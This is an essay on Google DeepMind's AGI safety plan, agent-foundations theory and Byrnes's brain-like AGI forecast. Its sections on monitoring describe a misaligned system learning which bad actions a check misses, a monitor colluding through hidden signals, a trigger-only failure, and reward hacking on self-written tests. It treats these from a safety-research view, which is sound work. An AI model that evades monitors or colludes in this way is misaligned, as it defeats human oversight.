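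Some failures are very hard for testers to trigger. A misaligned system could misbehave only when it sees the two prime factors of a certain huge number. The system could easily check the factors by multiplying them, but testers couldn't find them and so couldn't write the input that triggers the failure. Shah and colleagues suggest working instead on the network's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Developers would set these to represent the belief that the factors are present, then train the system to behave well in that state. They would have to avoid accidentally making the system believe that its developers want the bad behaviour.

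The general argument for robust training applies to almost any system that learns in a training stage, but the method based on activations needs a network whose internal state developers can read and change. Neither is guaranteed to work. Researchers don't know whether finding and fixing failures eventually produces a robust system or only removes the failures that are easy to find. A system that seems to have stopped failing may have learned to misbehave in ways the judge can't detect. Shah and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep some inspection methods out of training and use them only to test the trained system.

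### Monitoring

Monitoring has to catch the bad behaviour that remains once a system is in use. As an invented example, suppose that a system takes 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are bad. A cheap check catches 95 of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900. The number that go on to costly review is

$$95 + 0.01 \times 999{,}900 \approx 10{,}100$$

If each review took a minute, the reviewers would need about 168 hours a day in total, compared with almost 16,700 hours to review everything. This is why Shah and colleagues want the first check, which uses few resources, to miss as few bad actions as possible, even if it raises many false alarms. Later checks that use more resources can remove the false alarms, but a bad action that the first check lets through never reaches them. In the example, the first check misses five bad actions every day, and even one could be too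 many if the harm is severe.

Fewer than 1% of the flagged actions are bad, so shutting the system down at every alarm would make it useless. A developer could instead replace a suspicious action with one from a weaker but more trusted model. The developer could also have the system generate several alternatives and use the least suspicious one. If all of them look suspicious, the developer has more reason to investigate the system itself.

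The low-compute check needs well-calibrated uncertainty to decide which cases to pass on. Of the actions it rates as 10% likely to be harmful, about one in ten should be harmful. Language models' reports of their own uncertainty are unreliable. Researchers have tried training the models to state it in words, testing whether their answers stay the same when the input changes slightly, and estimating it from their activations. In its announcement of the plan, Google DeepMind (2025) says that a monitor that is unsure about an action should reject it or flag it for further review.

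The arithmetic in the example holds only if the system's behaviour consists of separate actions that a judge can understand, there is time to block a harmful one, and bad actions are rare. Most importantly, the check must catch 95% of the bad actions the system actually takes, but developers can measure the catch rate only on examples they already have. A misaligned system that worked out which bad actions the check misses could take only those, and the catch rate could fall to zero even if the check stayed the same. The measured rates could also become outdated if the system kept learning while in use.

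The monitor might also be misaligned and deliberately ignore the system's bad actions. To test for this, developers can slightly alter records of real behaviour to include a bad action and see whether the monitor reports it. The test works only if the monitor can't tell the altered records from real ones. Developers can also paraphrase the system's outputs before the monitor reads them, to make it harder for the two models to coordinate through hidden signals.

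### Guarantees or readiness

Having chosen rough methods that would be ready soon over ones with stronger theoretical guarantees, Shah and colleagues give priority to areas that already have empirical support or seem necessary for reducing risk. They name three areas as worth funding because they could provide more safety over a longer period:

- agent foundations
- the science of deep learning, which tries to explain what neural networks learn and why
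- formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification

In their view, none of these belongs in the main safety approach of a company at the frontier.

Theory still has a role under this assumption. Shah and colleagues plan to put most of their amplified oversight work into debate because its theoretical properties let them look for weaknesses before superhuman AI exists. They are less hopeful about weak-to-strong generalisation, in which developers train a strong model on flawed human judgments and try to make it generalise correctly anyway, because nobody understands generalisation well enough to rely on it. They also see an immediate use for formal methods in proving that the software confining an AI system has no bugs. That software is an ordinary program, so this is far easier than proving that a large neural network is safe.

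The paper gives two explanations for its preference for anytime measures. Its extended abstract attributes this preference to short timelines, but its chapter on assumptions describes it as the main effect of the current paradigm assumption. In the interview with Filan, Albanie also gave short timelines as the reason. It is clearer to separate the two explanations, since timelines determine when a safeguard has to be ready and the paradigm assumption determines what kind of system it has to work on.

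The science of deep learning is entirely about the current paradigm, so a developer who was confident in that paradigm and had several decades to work with would have every reason to make this research central to a safety plan. Only the shortage of time can explain why Shah and colleagues treat it as a longer-term bet. Agent foundations may also take too long, and its main attraction, that its results would apply to agents of any design, is worth less to a developer who already expects to know the design. Even so, Albanie told Filan that uncertainty about timelines justifies some diversity in the research portfolio, although some options would make little sense if progress were very fast.

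Another argument for empirical work is that researchers can learn from mistakes before the stakes are high. Shah told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that researchers can already make repeated attempts at interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and at the oversight of superhuman systems. But that experience is useful only if later systems are similar enough to today's, so the argument relies on the paradigm assumption as well as on smooth progress.

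In 2018, before language models dominated the field, Jan Leike and other DeepMind researchers took a similar direction. They proposed using people's feedback to train a model of what people want, then using that model to train AI agents. For tasks too difficult for people to judge, they would first train helper agents on easier parts of the problem. This approach to alignment also relied on machine learning, and it came with no proof that the resulting agents would be safe.

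### What Google DeepMind works on

The company's safety work in 2025 and 2026 largely fits these priorities. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team, the company's main group working on existential risk from AI, is "now fully in the midgame" and focuses more on getting its work into production. They still recommend the 2025 plan as the best account of their overall vision.

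Much of the published work is specific to LLMs. One example is Myopic Optimization with Nonmyopic Approval (MONA), a training method that Google DeepMind featured prominently in its announcement of the plan. A programming system might first write tests and then write code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning could teach it to write easy tests, because these lead to a higher reward later. Under MONA, the reward for the tests depends on whether an overseer approves of them when the system writes them, so it gains nothing by making a later reward easier to earn.

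Another example is research on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A monitor can read this text for signs of bad intentions. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) made such monitoring a subject of its joint research with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Shah and Farquhar list among their highlights their influence on how the field regards chains of thought. Such monitoring would be of little use on a system that didn't reason in readable text, even if learning and search had produced that system.

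Theory is a smaller but continuing part of the company's safety research. The entry *Google Deepmind* in an outside directory of AI safety research lists seven safety groups. Their subjects include amplified oversight, interpretability, automated alignment research, risk assessment, protection against misuse and loss of control. Only the Causal Incentives Working Group, which studies how training and rewards shape an agent's incentives, is mainly theoretical, though the work on amplified oversight includes the mathematics of debate. The directory gives no staff numbers or budgets, so it doesn't show what share of the company's effort goes to theory. Counting papers would probably exaggerate that share, because work on production systems leads to fewer publications.

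Two debate papers, the prover-estimator paper and the 2026 paper on the judge's reading, each have six authors, two of whom work at Google DeepMind. The others work at universities or elsewhere, or did the research at the UK AI Security Institute. Both papers are about supervising a powerful system and don't address what goals it would have without supervision. The company has also published theory closer to agent foundations, including a 2025 theorem about the world models that general agents must have and the discussion of AIXI by Genewein and colleagues. It does some of the research that its plan treats as a longer bet, but the safeguards it is preparing for use are mostly for models trained with today's methods.

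## The case for theory that does not depend on how AI is built

Developers can test a safeguard only on existing AI systems, but they need it to work on later ones, which will be more capable and may have a different design. Researchers in agent foundations see this as the main weakness of ML-native safety work, which is research done on today's machine-learning systems and built into their training and use. A mathematical result about agents in general would apply to any later system that met its assumptions. This argument is stronger if a paradigm shift is coming, but it has some force even if the current paradigm continues, since a more capable model could defeat a safeguard that worked on a weaker one.

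### Why good test results may not carry over

John Wentworth makes this case in *Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay for newcomers to alignment. He starts with a deliberately simple plan: people label actions or outcomes as good or bad, and developers train an AI to pursue the good ones. He expects it to fail in two ways, which closely match specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. He compares the second to human evolution, which selected people for having children, yet people now use condoms. With both failures, the results look fine at first.

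The errors may well be small at first too. Wentworth expects them to grow once a system optimises hard, because of Goodhart's law: when people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. His example is a story about a Soviet nail factory that planners rewarded for the number of nails it made, so it produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they switched to rewarding total weight, it produced heavy lumps of steel.

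Many people conclude that every measure must fail in the end, but Wentworth disagrees. Suppose that engineers want to be sure that a device's radio emissions reveal nothing about the signals inside it, and they design it so that the two have zero correlation. An adversary can still exploit more complicated statistical patterns. As an invented example, let the signal $X$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the emission be $Y = X^2$. The correlation is zero, yet anyone who picks up $Y = 0$ knows that $X$ is 0. The engineers should have required zero *mutual information*:

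$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This quantity is zero only when $X$ and $Y$ are independent, and in the example it is about 0.92 bits. If it were zero, no adversary could learn anything from the emissions, however hard they tried. Wentworth calls a definition like this the "True Name" of a concept, a formulation "sufficiently robust that one can apply lots of optimization pressure" without breaking it.

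A reader of *Why Agent Foundations?* objected that no real device has exactly zero mutual information. Wentworth replied that "Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation". Suppose that a proxy $\hat{u}$ never differs from the true value $u$ by more than $\varepsilon$ in *any* situation. Let $\hat{x}$ be the best option according to the proxy and $x^*$ the option that is really best. Then

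$$u(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; \hat{u}(\hat{x}) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat{u}(x^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; u(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

If a proxy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true objective in every situation, a system loses at most $2\varepsilon$ by optimising it, however hard it does so. A proxy is dangerous when it is accurate in the situations people have checked but badly wrong in others, because hard optimisation tends to lead to unchecked situations. More testing under familiar conditions would not reveal the problem.

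For AI, Wentworth would like a True Name for human values, or at least for something that reliably points to them. He notes that markets and reputations get people good nails without anyone writing down what makes a nail valuable. He would also like True Names for "optimiser" and "goal", so that researchers could look inside a trained system and see whether it had a goal they didn't intend. He grants that people sometimes find a sound method before they have the theory. The one-time pad, an encryption method, seemed secure long before anyone could prove it was. But people also repeatedly got encryption wrong, sometimes with disastrous results, and without a theory they couldn't easily tell which parts of a method mattered.

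### Agents inside the world they act on

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, did much of the early work in agent foundations. *Embedded Agency* (2019), its informal survey of the open problems, starts from a flaw in the usual models of rational action, which treat an agent as separate from its environment, like a person playing a video game. AIXI has this flaw because it does its calculations outside the world it predicts.

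A real AI system is part of the world. It has no ready-made function that gives the result of each possible action. Its model of the world has to fit inside that world, so it must leave much out. It also has to reason about itself as a physical thing whose parts can change and work against one another. These difficulties would arise for an LLM, a Bayesian agent or a brain upload, because each would run on hardware in the world it acted on.

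Vanessa Kosoy's research programme begins with learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well a learner can do with a given amount of experience. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a 2023 overview, she lists its key problems and describes a hypothetical way to make an AI reliably learn a user's values and act on them. Her work also tackles the problem of a world too big for the agent to model. Ordinary Bayesian methods work best when one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right, which is unlikely if the agent is much smaller than the world. Kosoy's "infra-Bayesian" hypotheses can leave some matters open. Each allows a whole set $C$ of probability distributions, and the agent picks the action with the best worst case:

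$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{p \in C} \mathbb{E}_p[\,U \mid a\,]$$

Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. A picnic is worth 10 in dry weather and nothing in rain, so its worst-case expected value is 4. A museum visit is worth 5 in any weather, so the agent chooses the museum.

The infra-Bayesian approach assumes that the agent learns, but it doesn't require neural networks or gradient descent. It therefore covers roughly the systems that Shah and colleagues include in their wide definition of the current paradigm, and it could remain relevant if developers replaced gradient-trained foundation models with another kind of learner.

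### A theorem about any sufficiently capable agent

Google DeepMind itself produced one of the clearest examples of a result that doesn't depend on an agent's design. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent could become general without learning how its environment works. Some AI systems plan with an explicit model of the world, while "model-free" systems learn directly what to do in each situation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the model-free approach could be enough for intelligent behaviour, since the world is its own best model.

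The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states and an agent with at least two possible actions. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. A *world model* here is a set of estimates $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ whose errors stay within a known limit.

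People give the agent goals. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, takes a goal and everything that has happened so far and returns the next action. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, the agent does nearly as well as the best possible policy:

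$$P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

If $\delta = 0.1$, for instance, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible policy would. This is an assumption about competence only. It doesn't matter how developers built or trained the agent, or whether its preferences are consistent. From the policy of any such agent, one can calculate a world model that satisfies

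$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets and watching which side it takes. Suppose that an observer wants to know the probability $p$ that a certain button opens a door:

1. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. Both involve pressing the button ten times, with the door closing again after each press. The agent succeeds at "few" if the door opens at most $r$ times, and at "many" if it opens more than $r$ times.
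2. The agent has to commit to "few" or "many" with its first action, so the observer can see which it prefers.
3. The number of openings $X$ follows the binomial distribution, so the chance of success with "few" is $P(X \le r) = \sum_{k=0}^{r} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$.
4. The observer repeats the question with larger and larger values of $r$ and notes where the agent switches from "many" to "few".

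If $p$ is 30%, "few" has a 38% chance of success when $r = 2$ and a 65% chance when $r = 3$, so a perfect agent switches at $r = 3$. An observer who sees this can infer that $p$ lies between about 26% and 35%. With 100 presses, the range would be about one percentage point wide. The observer can build the whole world model by doing the same for every combination of state, action and result.

An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point if the two sides of the bet have similar odds. But at $r = 2$, choosing "few" would give it only 62% of the best possible chance of success, so an agent with $\delta$ below 0.38 must still choose "many". For $p = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and a depth of 101, the general formula limits the error to about 7 percentage points. At a depth of 901, the same limit applies even to an agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may do far worse than the best policy. So an unreliable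 agent must still contain a good model if it can handle long enough goals.

An agent that pursues goals only for the next step needs no such model. It can learn which of two buttons is more likely to open a door without learning how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover anything about the probabilities from such an agent's policy.

They also tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

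*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state of the environment and to agents that choose some actions at random. Random choices make the estimate less accurate, and the proof for agents that make them requires $\delta$ to be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the result requires competence at far fewer goals than the original statement suggests.

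### What the theorem offers for safety

Several proposals for safe AI need an accurate model of the world, for instance to check a plan before an agent carries it out. Richens and colleagues point out that capable agents may soon act in areas that people can't model. In principle, people could then extract a model from the agent, and the model would get more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks.

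The theorem uses only the agent's choices, so the same procedure would work on any agent that met the assumptions, whether it was a transformer, a network produced by evolutionary search or a brain upload. By comparison, interpretability researchers usually train a separate tool to read a particular network's activations, and may have to retrain it when the network changes.

It is much less useful for understanding misalignment, because it assumes that the agent competently pursues whatever goal people give it. If a system had its own goal and chose its answers to mislead the observer, that assumption would fail and the extracted probabilities could be wrong. Even a perfect world model would show what the agent expected to happen but not what it wanted.

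The error limit is also weakest for rare events, which are often important in preventing severe harm. If an outcome has a probability of one in a thousand, and $\delta$ is again 0.1 and the depth 101, the possible error is about 0.47 percentage points, almost five times the true probability. An agent could meet the competence assumption and still treat the outcome as impossible.

Richens and colleagues caution that they prove only that the policy contains the information. They don't show that the agent uses it to plan or "knows" it in any deeper sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of "world model" remains ambiguous, and that even a plain policy can count as implicitly containing one.

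The method would be difficult to use outside a toy environment. An environment with 20 states and five actions already has 2,000 probabilities to estimate, and the real world has no ready-made list of states. An agent that started out ignorant, as AIXI would, might not meet the competence assumption until it had learned a great deal.

### The case for studying the AI that people are building

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later helped propose debate, argued for working on the alignment of "prosaic" AGI, which developers might build by scaling up existing techniques without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He reasoned that researchers could start at once because they already knew roughly what such AGI would look like, and that if AGI did arrive this way, it might arrive early and leave them little time. Shah and colleagues later gave much the same reasons for their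 plan.

Another objection is that a useful theory of agents may not exist. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the dispute, traces the phrase "realism about rationality" to Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, in September 2018. He defined it as "a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation and prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is a useful idea in biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for a particular organism's fitness, because it depends on almost everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was probably more like fitness, observing that human intelligence and neural networks are both messy.

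Abram Demski, who worked on embedded agency at MIRI, replied that he also thought rationality was more like fitness, but that biologists still benefited from a theory of evolution and he wanted something like it for agents. Ngo then refined his objection, saying he doubted that perfect rationality was a coherent idea and thought researchers would learn more by studying how actual intelligence works than by studying its ideal limit. Demski partly agreed, but said MIRI's work was largely an attempt to bring the ideal closer to agents with limited computing power.

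Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's plan, accepted that a theory of rationality might exist but doubted that it would be precise enough to help. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python can ignore the machine code underneath, and the designer of that code can ignore the physics of transistors. People can stack many such layers because each is extremely reliable. Shah argued that people can also build things "one level above" an imprecise theory, as they have used theories of management to run better companies, but that going further is very hard. He thought that real AGI systems would be at least two levels above MIRI's theories, with machine learning in between. For Shah, the crux was whether a theory of rationality could be "sufficiently precise to build hierarchies of abstraction". He guessed that it could not, but said he held the whole argument with weak confidence.

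Demski had in mind the kind of confidence that arguments in computer security provide. He said a good security argument rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and doesn't need a precise prediction of what an attacker will do. Shah answered that those assumptions would have to be about the system that developers actually build, and that an imprecise theory would give people little reason to trust the assumptions. Another participant pointed out that engineers can build reliable systems from unreliable parts if they know how often the parts fail. For example, a computer can keep working after some of its transistors stop. Shah agreed that this would help, but he didn't expect theories of rationality to come with error estimates that precise.

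Shah recognised that conceptual safety work on machine learning was imprecise too, but he was more hopeful about it because it dealt directly with existing systems, so one imprecise layer might be enough. If developers switched to a very different kind of AI, that work would also have to carry over to a system it wasn't about, and an imprecise understanding of LLMs might be no better a guide to that system than an imprecise theory of agents.

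Shah also conceded that MIRI's approach would look better if people had to get everything right before a sudden jump in capabilities, because they couldn't learn as much from experiments first. He still wasn't convinced it was the right strategy. The plan's assumption of approximate continuity rules out such a jump, so it also supports the preference for empirical work.

Ngo later said that he had come to endorse something very close to the position he had once criticised. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he writes that "the principles of agency are scale-free", and that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can therefore improve technical work on alignment. The best-known statement of the sceptical view no longer has its author's support, though this doesn't settle the dispute.

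### Whether the theory will be ready

Agent foundations has produced real mathematics. In 2016 MIRI researchers published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. No efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against these probabilities while risking only a limited amount. The method was a major advance in describing how an agent with limited computing power should reason, though the algorithm needs too much computation to be practical. More recent papers by Kosoy and her collaborators extend learning theory. One gives limits on how far a learner falls short when its hypotheses allow sets of probability distributions, and another studies learners that may give several answers at once. Cifuentes did his work on world models at Dovetail Research, which specialises in agent foundations.

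None of this is a safeguard that a developer could put on a large model today, and it is hard to measure how close the field is to one. Alex Altair, who works in the field, explains in *Agent foundations* that his research isn't quite science or mathematics in the usual sense. A scientist can test a theory against new observations, and a mathematician can prove a theorem whether or not it describes anything real. Researchers in agent foundations want a definition that captures what real agents have in common, and neither a successful test nor a proof is enough to show that they have found it.

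In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI announced a shift towards policy and public outreach because it thought researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment fast enough to keep up with progress in AI. This is evidence against relying on agent foundations, and it comes from the organisation most closely associated with that approach. But it gives little support to ML-native work, because MIRI was pessimistic about technical alignment in general and concluded that people should slow the development of AI.

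Some researchers have kept working on theory despite the same worry. Demski told Shah that he too was pessimistic about finishing in time. He carried on because he was even more pessimistic about a good outcome without the theory, so his work was most useful in futures where there was enough time. A reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that AI systems that automate alignment research could work on Kosoy's problems. The shortage of human researchers would then matter less, but people would need to trust the systems' work, and somebody would first have to formulate good problems for them.

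Google DeepMind looks less far ahead. Shah said in a 2026 interview, *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, that his team's time horizon varied with the work but was "often somewhere between three months and five years". Christiano's forecast gives some support to such a short horizon. According to 80,000 Hours, he said in a 2026 lecture series that capabilities would probably improve much faster in 2027 and 2028 as AI automated AI research. If he is right, a theory that needs ten more years of human work may come too late. But automated research could also produce new kinds of AI sooner, which would make experience with today's models outdated sooner.

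Mowshowitz objects to the plan's focus on near-term strategies. He writes that giving up longer-term investment would be "a major mistake if done collectively". He doesn't think smooth progress is a good reason to wait, because risks that everyone can see coming may still arrive very quickly. Ideally, he would leave the long-term research to universities, but he thinks they are too slow, too short of resources and too unwilling to take risks. Researchers outside the companies and universities depend mostly on AI safety charities, which can support only so many people. He says Google doesn't have to do everything, but it "seems like a great spot for such work".

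His objection is about the whole industry, so it holds even if Shah and colleagues made a reasonable choice for their own company. If each developer leaves the longer bets to others for the same good reasons, nobody makes them. The danger seems real, because Reed (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, reports that the leading companies all have broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence. The founder of Resolution, a new nonprofit pursuing a range of neglected research bets, told him the plans could work but nobody had a strong argument that they would.

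Government money can also fill part of the gap, though it doesn't always go to theory that would still apply after a paradigm shift. The UK AI Security Institute wants researchers to develop a theory of training that could predict when a model is likely to become deceptive, so that developers could intervene before it did. Such a theory might be more useful than agent foundations while developers still train large neural networks, but much less useful if they stopped.

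### Whether theory would fit a new paradigm better

The theorem by Richens and colleagues would still be true after a paradigm shift. Its assumptions are about the environment, the goals and the agent's competence, and a new kind of AI might meet them about as well as today's systems do. But today's systems act in a world that breaks several of those assumptions, and the new ones would act in the same world. The theorem would apply to them about as well as it applies now, which isn't very well. A safeguard tuned to LLMs fits today's systems much better, but its fit could also worsen more. Which would be more useful after the shift depends on how different the new systems were.

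General theories can also depend on assumptions that their users don't notice. Wentworth gave an example in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP. Some well-known theorems imply that if nobody can extract free money from a system by trading with it, the system behaves as if it were maximising a single utility function. Nobody can extract free money from an ideal financial market, so Wentworth tried to find its utility function, but then came across an older result in economics that such a market may not have one. A market's trades can depend on how wealth is divided among the traders, as well as on their total wealth. An AI system made of many interacting parts could fail to fit the theorems in the same way, whatever paradigm it came from.

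Richens and colleagues describe a similar problem with the "good regulator theorem" of 1970. The theorem shows, under strong assumptions, only that the best controller doesn't act at random. People often cite it as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of that system, but a controller that did the same thing in every situation could count as a "model" in the theorem's sense.

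One clear advantage of theory is that a theorem lists its assumptions. An experiment's results may depend on some feature of the model that the experimenters never thought to record, and they may find out only when a new model lacks it. A developer with a new kind of AI could check which of a theorem's assumptions still held. Parts of Google DeepMind's own plan share this advantage. Before relying on debate, for example, the developer would know to check whether the new system could put its reasons into words and whether training had brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.

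## The case that AGI will need a different kind of system

Researchers in agent foundations want results that would still hold after any paradigm shift. Other critics of the focus on LLMs expect a particular kind of shift. They think LLMs lack something that AGI will need, and they propose ways to supply it. The proposals differ in how much of today's technology they would keep, and most would count as ordinary progress under Google DeepMind's wide definition of the current paradigm.

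### The brain as an existence proof

The most detailed case comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AGI safety at the Astera Institute, a research nonprofit. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he points out that people can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without help from any other kind of mind. LLMs could not do this when he wrote, because people had to step in repeatedly to assign tasks and keep the project on track. Byrnes expects LLMs will never manage it, even with better training and scaffolding.

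Human brains do such things, so some algorithm must be able to. Byrnes attributes most of this ability to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he thinks is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out with random settings. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. This one design let people learn to see, speak and move, and later invent farming, computers and rockets, which had no obvious connection to survival on the African savannah. The design also has to fit in the human genome, which holds only about 750 megabytes of information. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs don't have. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a simulation that matches its abilities. He takes this as evidence that an important learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

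He calls a future AI built on the same principles *brain-like AGI*. It would predict what its actions would lead to, estimate how rewarding the results would be, and choose accordingly. The most similar existing system is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari video games by building its own model of each game and planning with it. Brain-like AGI would also keep learning for as long as it ran. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he says the term doesn't mean a copy of a particular brain, a network of spiking neurons or a product of evolutionary search.

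Continual learning is central to Byrnes's view of what LLMs lack. People can generate new ideas, select the good ones and build on them for thousands of years without anyone supplying the answers. An LLM can work with a new idea in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. But its weights stay the same, and he thinks the context window can't hold whole new fields of knowledge. Developers could have a model pick out its best work and train on it, but he expects some mistakes would get through, become fixed in the weights and cause more mistakes.

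The brain proves that a small physical system can have human-level intelligence, but LLMs might still reach the same abilities by a different route. An algorithm can be hard to find even if its description is short, since evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain.

Byrnes has made his claim about LLMs more precise since 2025. By early 2026 he had stopped saying that they would plateau, because they might keep improving at many tasks and still be unable to build up knowledge indefinitely. He also said that, if pressed to guess earlier, he would probably have underestimated what they could do. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that have since produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Such results make it hard to argue that LLMs only repeat what people have written, but they don't refute Byrnes's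 narrower claim about what a system could build up over years without new human data.

### A small computer and very little warning

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. He also says that the training would take at least 1,000 times less computation than developers were using for LLMs in 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training GPT-4 took $2 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, so a brain-like AGI would need at most about

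$$\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{1{,}000} = 2 \times 10^{22}$$

Ten H100s, data-centre chips that can each do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, could do this in about 23 days at full speed. This is close to Byrnes's guess of a couple of weeks on roughly that much hardware. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and governments could not control that training by watching the largest data centres.

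These figures come from his views about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend them in the essay. He does point out that learning algorithms already differ in how much computation they need for the same performance. For example, researchers found in 2020 that transformers and an older type of network, the LSTM, followed different curves. This shows that a new algorithm could be more efficient, but not that it would be 1,000 times more efficient.

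Byrnes also expects very little warning. He thinks that once brain-like AI does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, 0 to 30 person-years of research could turn it into superintelligence. He says that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, has LLMs crossing the same gap with millions of person-years of work. He expects brain-like AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in at most two calendar years, and possibly in almost no time.

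Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI would take a lot of work to develop, but that most of this work would come before anyone noticed. LLMs became useful early because they could copy the knowledge in human text. A system that learned from scratch would be unimpressive until it could work out language and difficult concepts for itself, and by then its developers would have solved most of the problems in building superintelligence. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level takes little more. Developers could also make a brain-like AGI larger, run it faster and have many copies work together.

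Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disagreed in a comment on the essay. He expects the first versions of a new paradigm to be inefficient and to run on huge clusters of chips, perhaps in combination with LLMs. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research, which would give people some warning.

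Greenblatt also used Go to question how quickly a system would pass through the human range. He measured skill in standard deviations (SD) above the median player, with a skilled player at about 2 and a strongly superhuman one at about 7.5. He estimated that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 SD for every tenfold increase in computation, so getting from one level to the other would take 30 to 300 times as much. For AI systems that are about as good as top human experts, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 SD. If that rate held for the whole climb, the increase would be

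$$10^{5.5/1.2} \approx 38{,}000$$

Byrnes had already looked for a bottleneck that could make the transition slow. It would have to let a system do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he couldn't think of one. Greenblatt suggested that the algorithm might start out 1,000 times less efficient than the brain's and take a long time to improve. This is a plausible bottleneck, and since nobody has built the system, the figure of 0 to 30 person-years can't be checked against any record of progress.

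The worry would remain even if that figure were far too low. If the work took 3,000 person-years, 100 times Byrnes's upper estimate, a company with 3,000 researchers could in principle do it in a year, so safeguards for the new system would still have to be ready before the system looked important.

Byrnes guesses that this will happen "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025. He thinks a lot can change in five years, since LLMs went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. But he doubts that researchers will get there sooner, given how far they have to go. Shah and colleagues argue for the current paradigm mainly over the period to about 2030, when Byrnes's range begins, so both forecasts could be right.

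### The objections Byrnes answers

One of the four objections Byrnes answers in *Foom & Doom 1* is that if a much more powerful method existed, somebody would already have found it, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technology but gives examples of simple ideas that came late, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with a million-dollar prize, and the eventual proof could still be elegant.

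These examples show that a simple idea can stay undiscovered for a long time, but not that one is likely to be undiscovered here. Byrnes's stronger reply is that the cortex runs a powerful learning algorithm that nobody has managed to reproduce. That is good evidence that something is left to find, but much weaker evidence that a small group will find all of it at once. Genewein and colleagues report that past gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms came largely from many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes says this account is somewhat misleading even for LLMs, and that where it is true, the reasons are specific to LLMs and wouldn't apply to brain-like AGI.

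Another objection is that LLMs will become superintelligent before any rival is ready. Byrnes replies that they won't, whatever data, reinforcement learning or scaffolding developers add. He says he won't argue for this in the essay and that people will find out fairly soon. Much of his case depends on this claim, so a reader who thinks it false has little reason to accept the rest of his forecast. He admits that he could be wrong, and he encourages others to prepare for the possibility that LLMs will become superintelligent.

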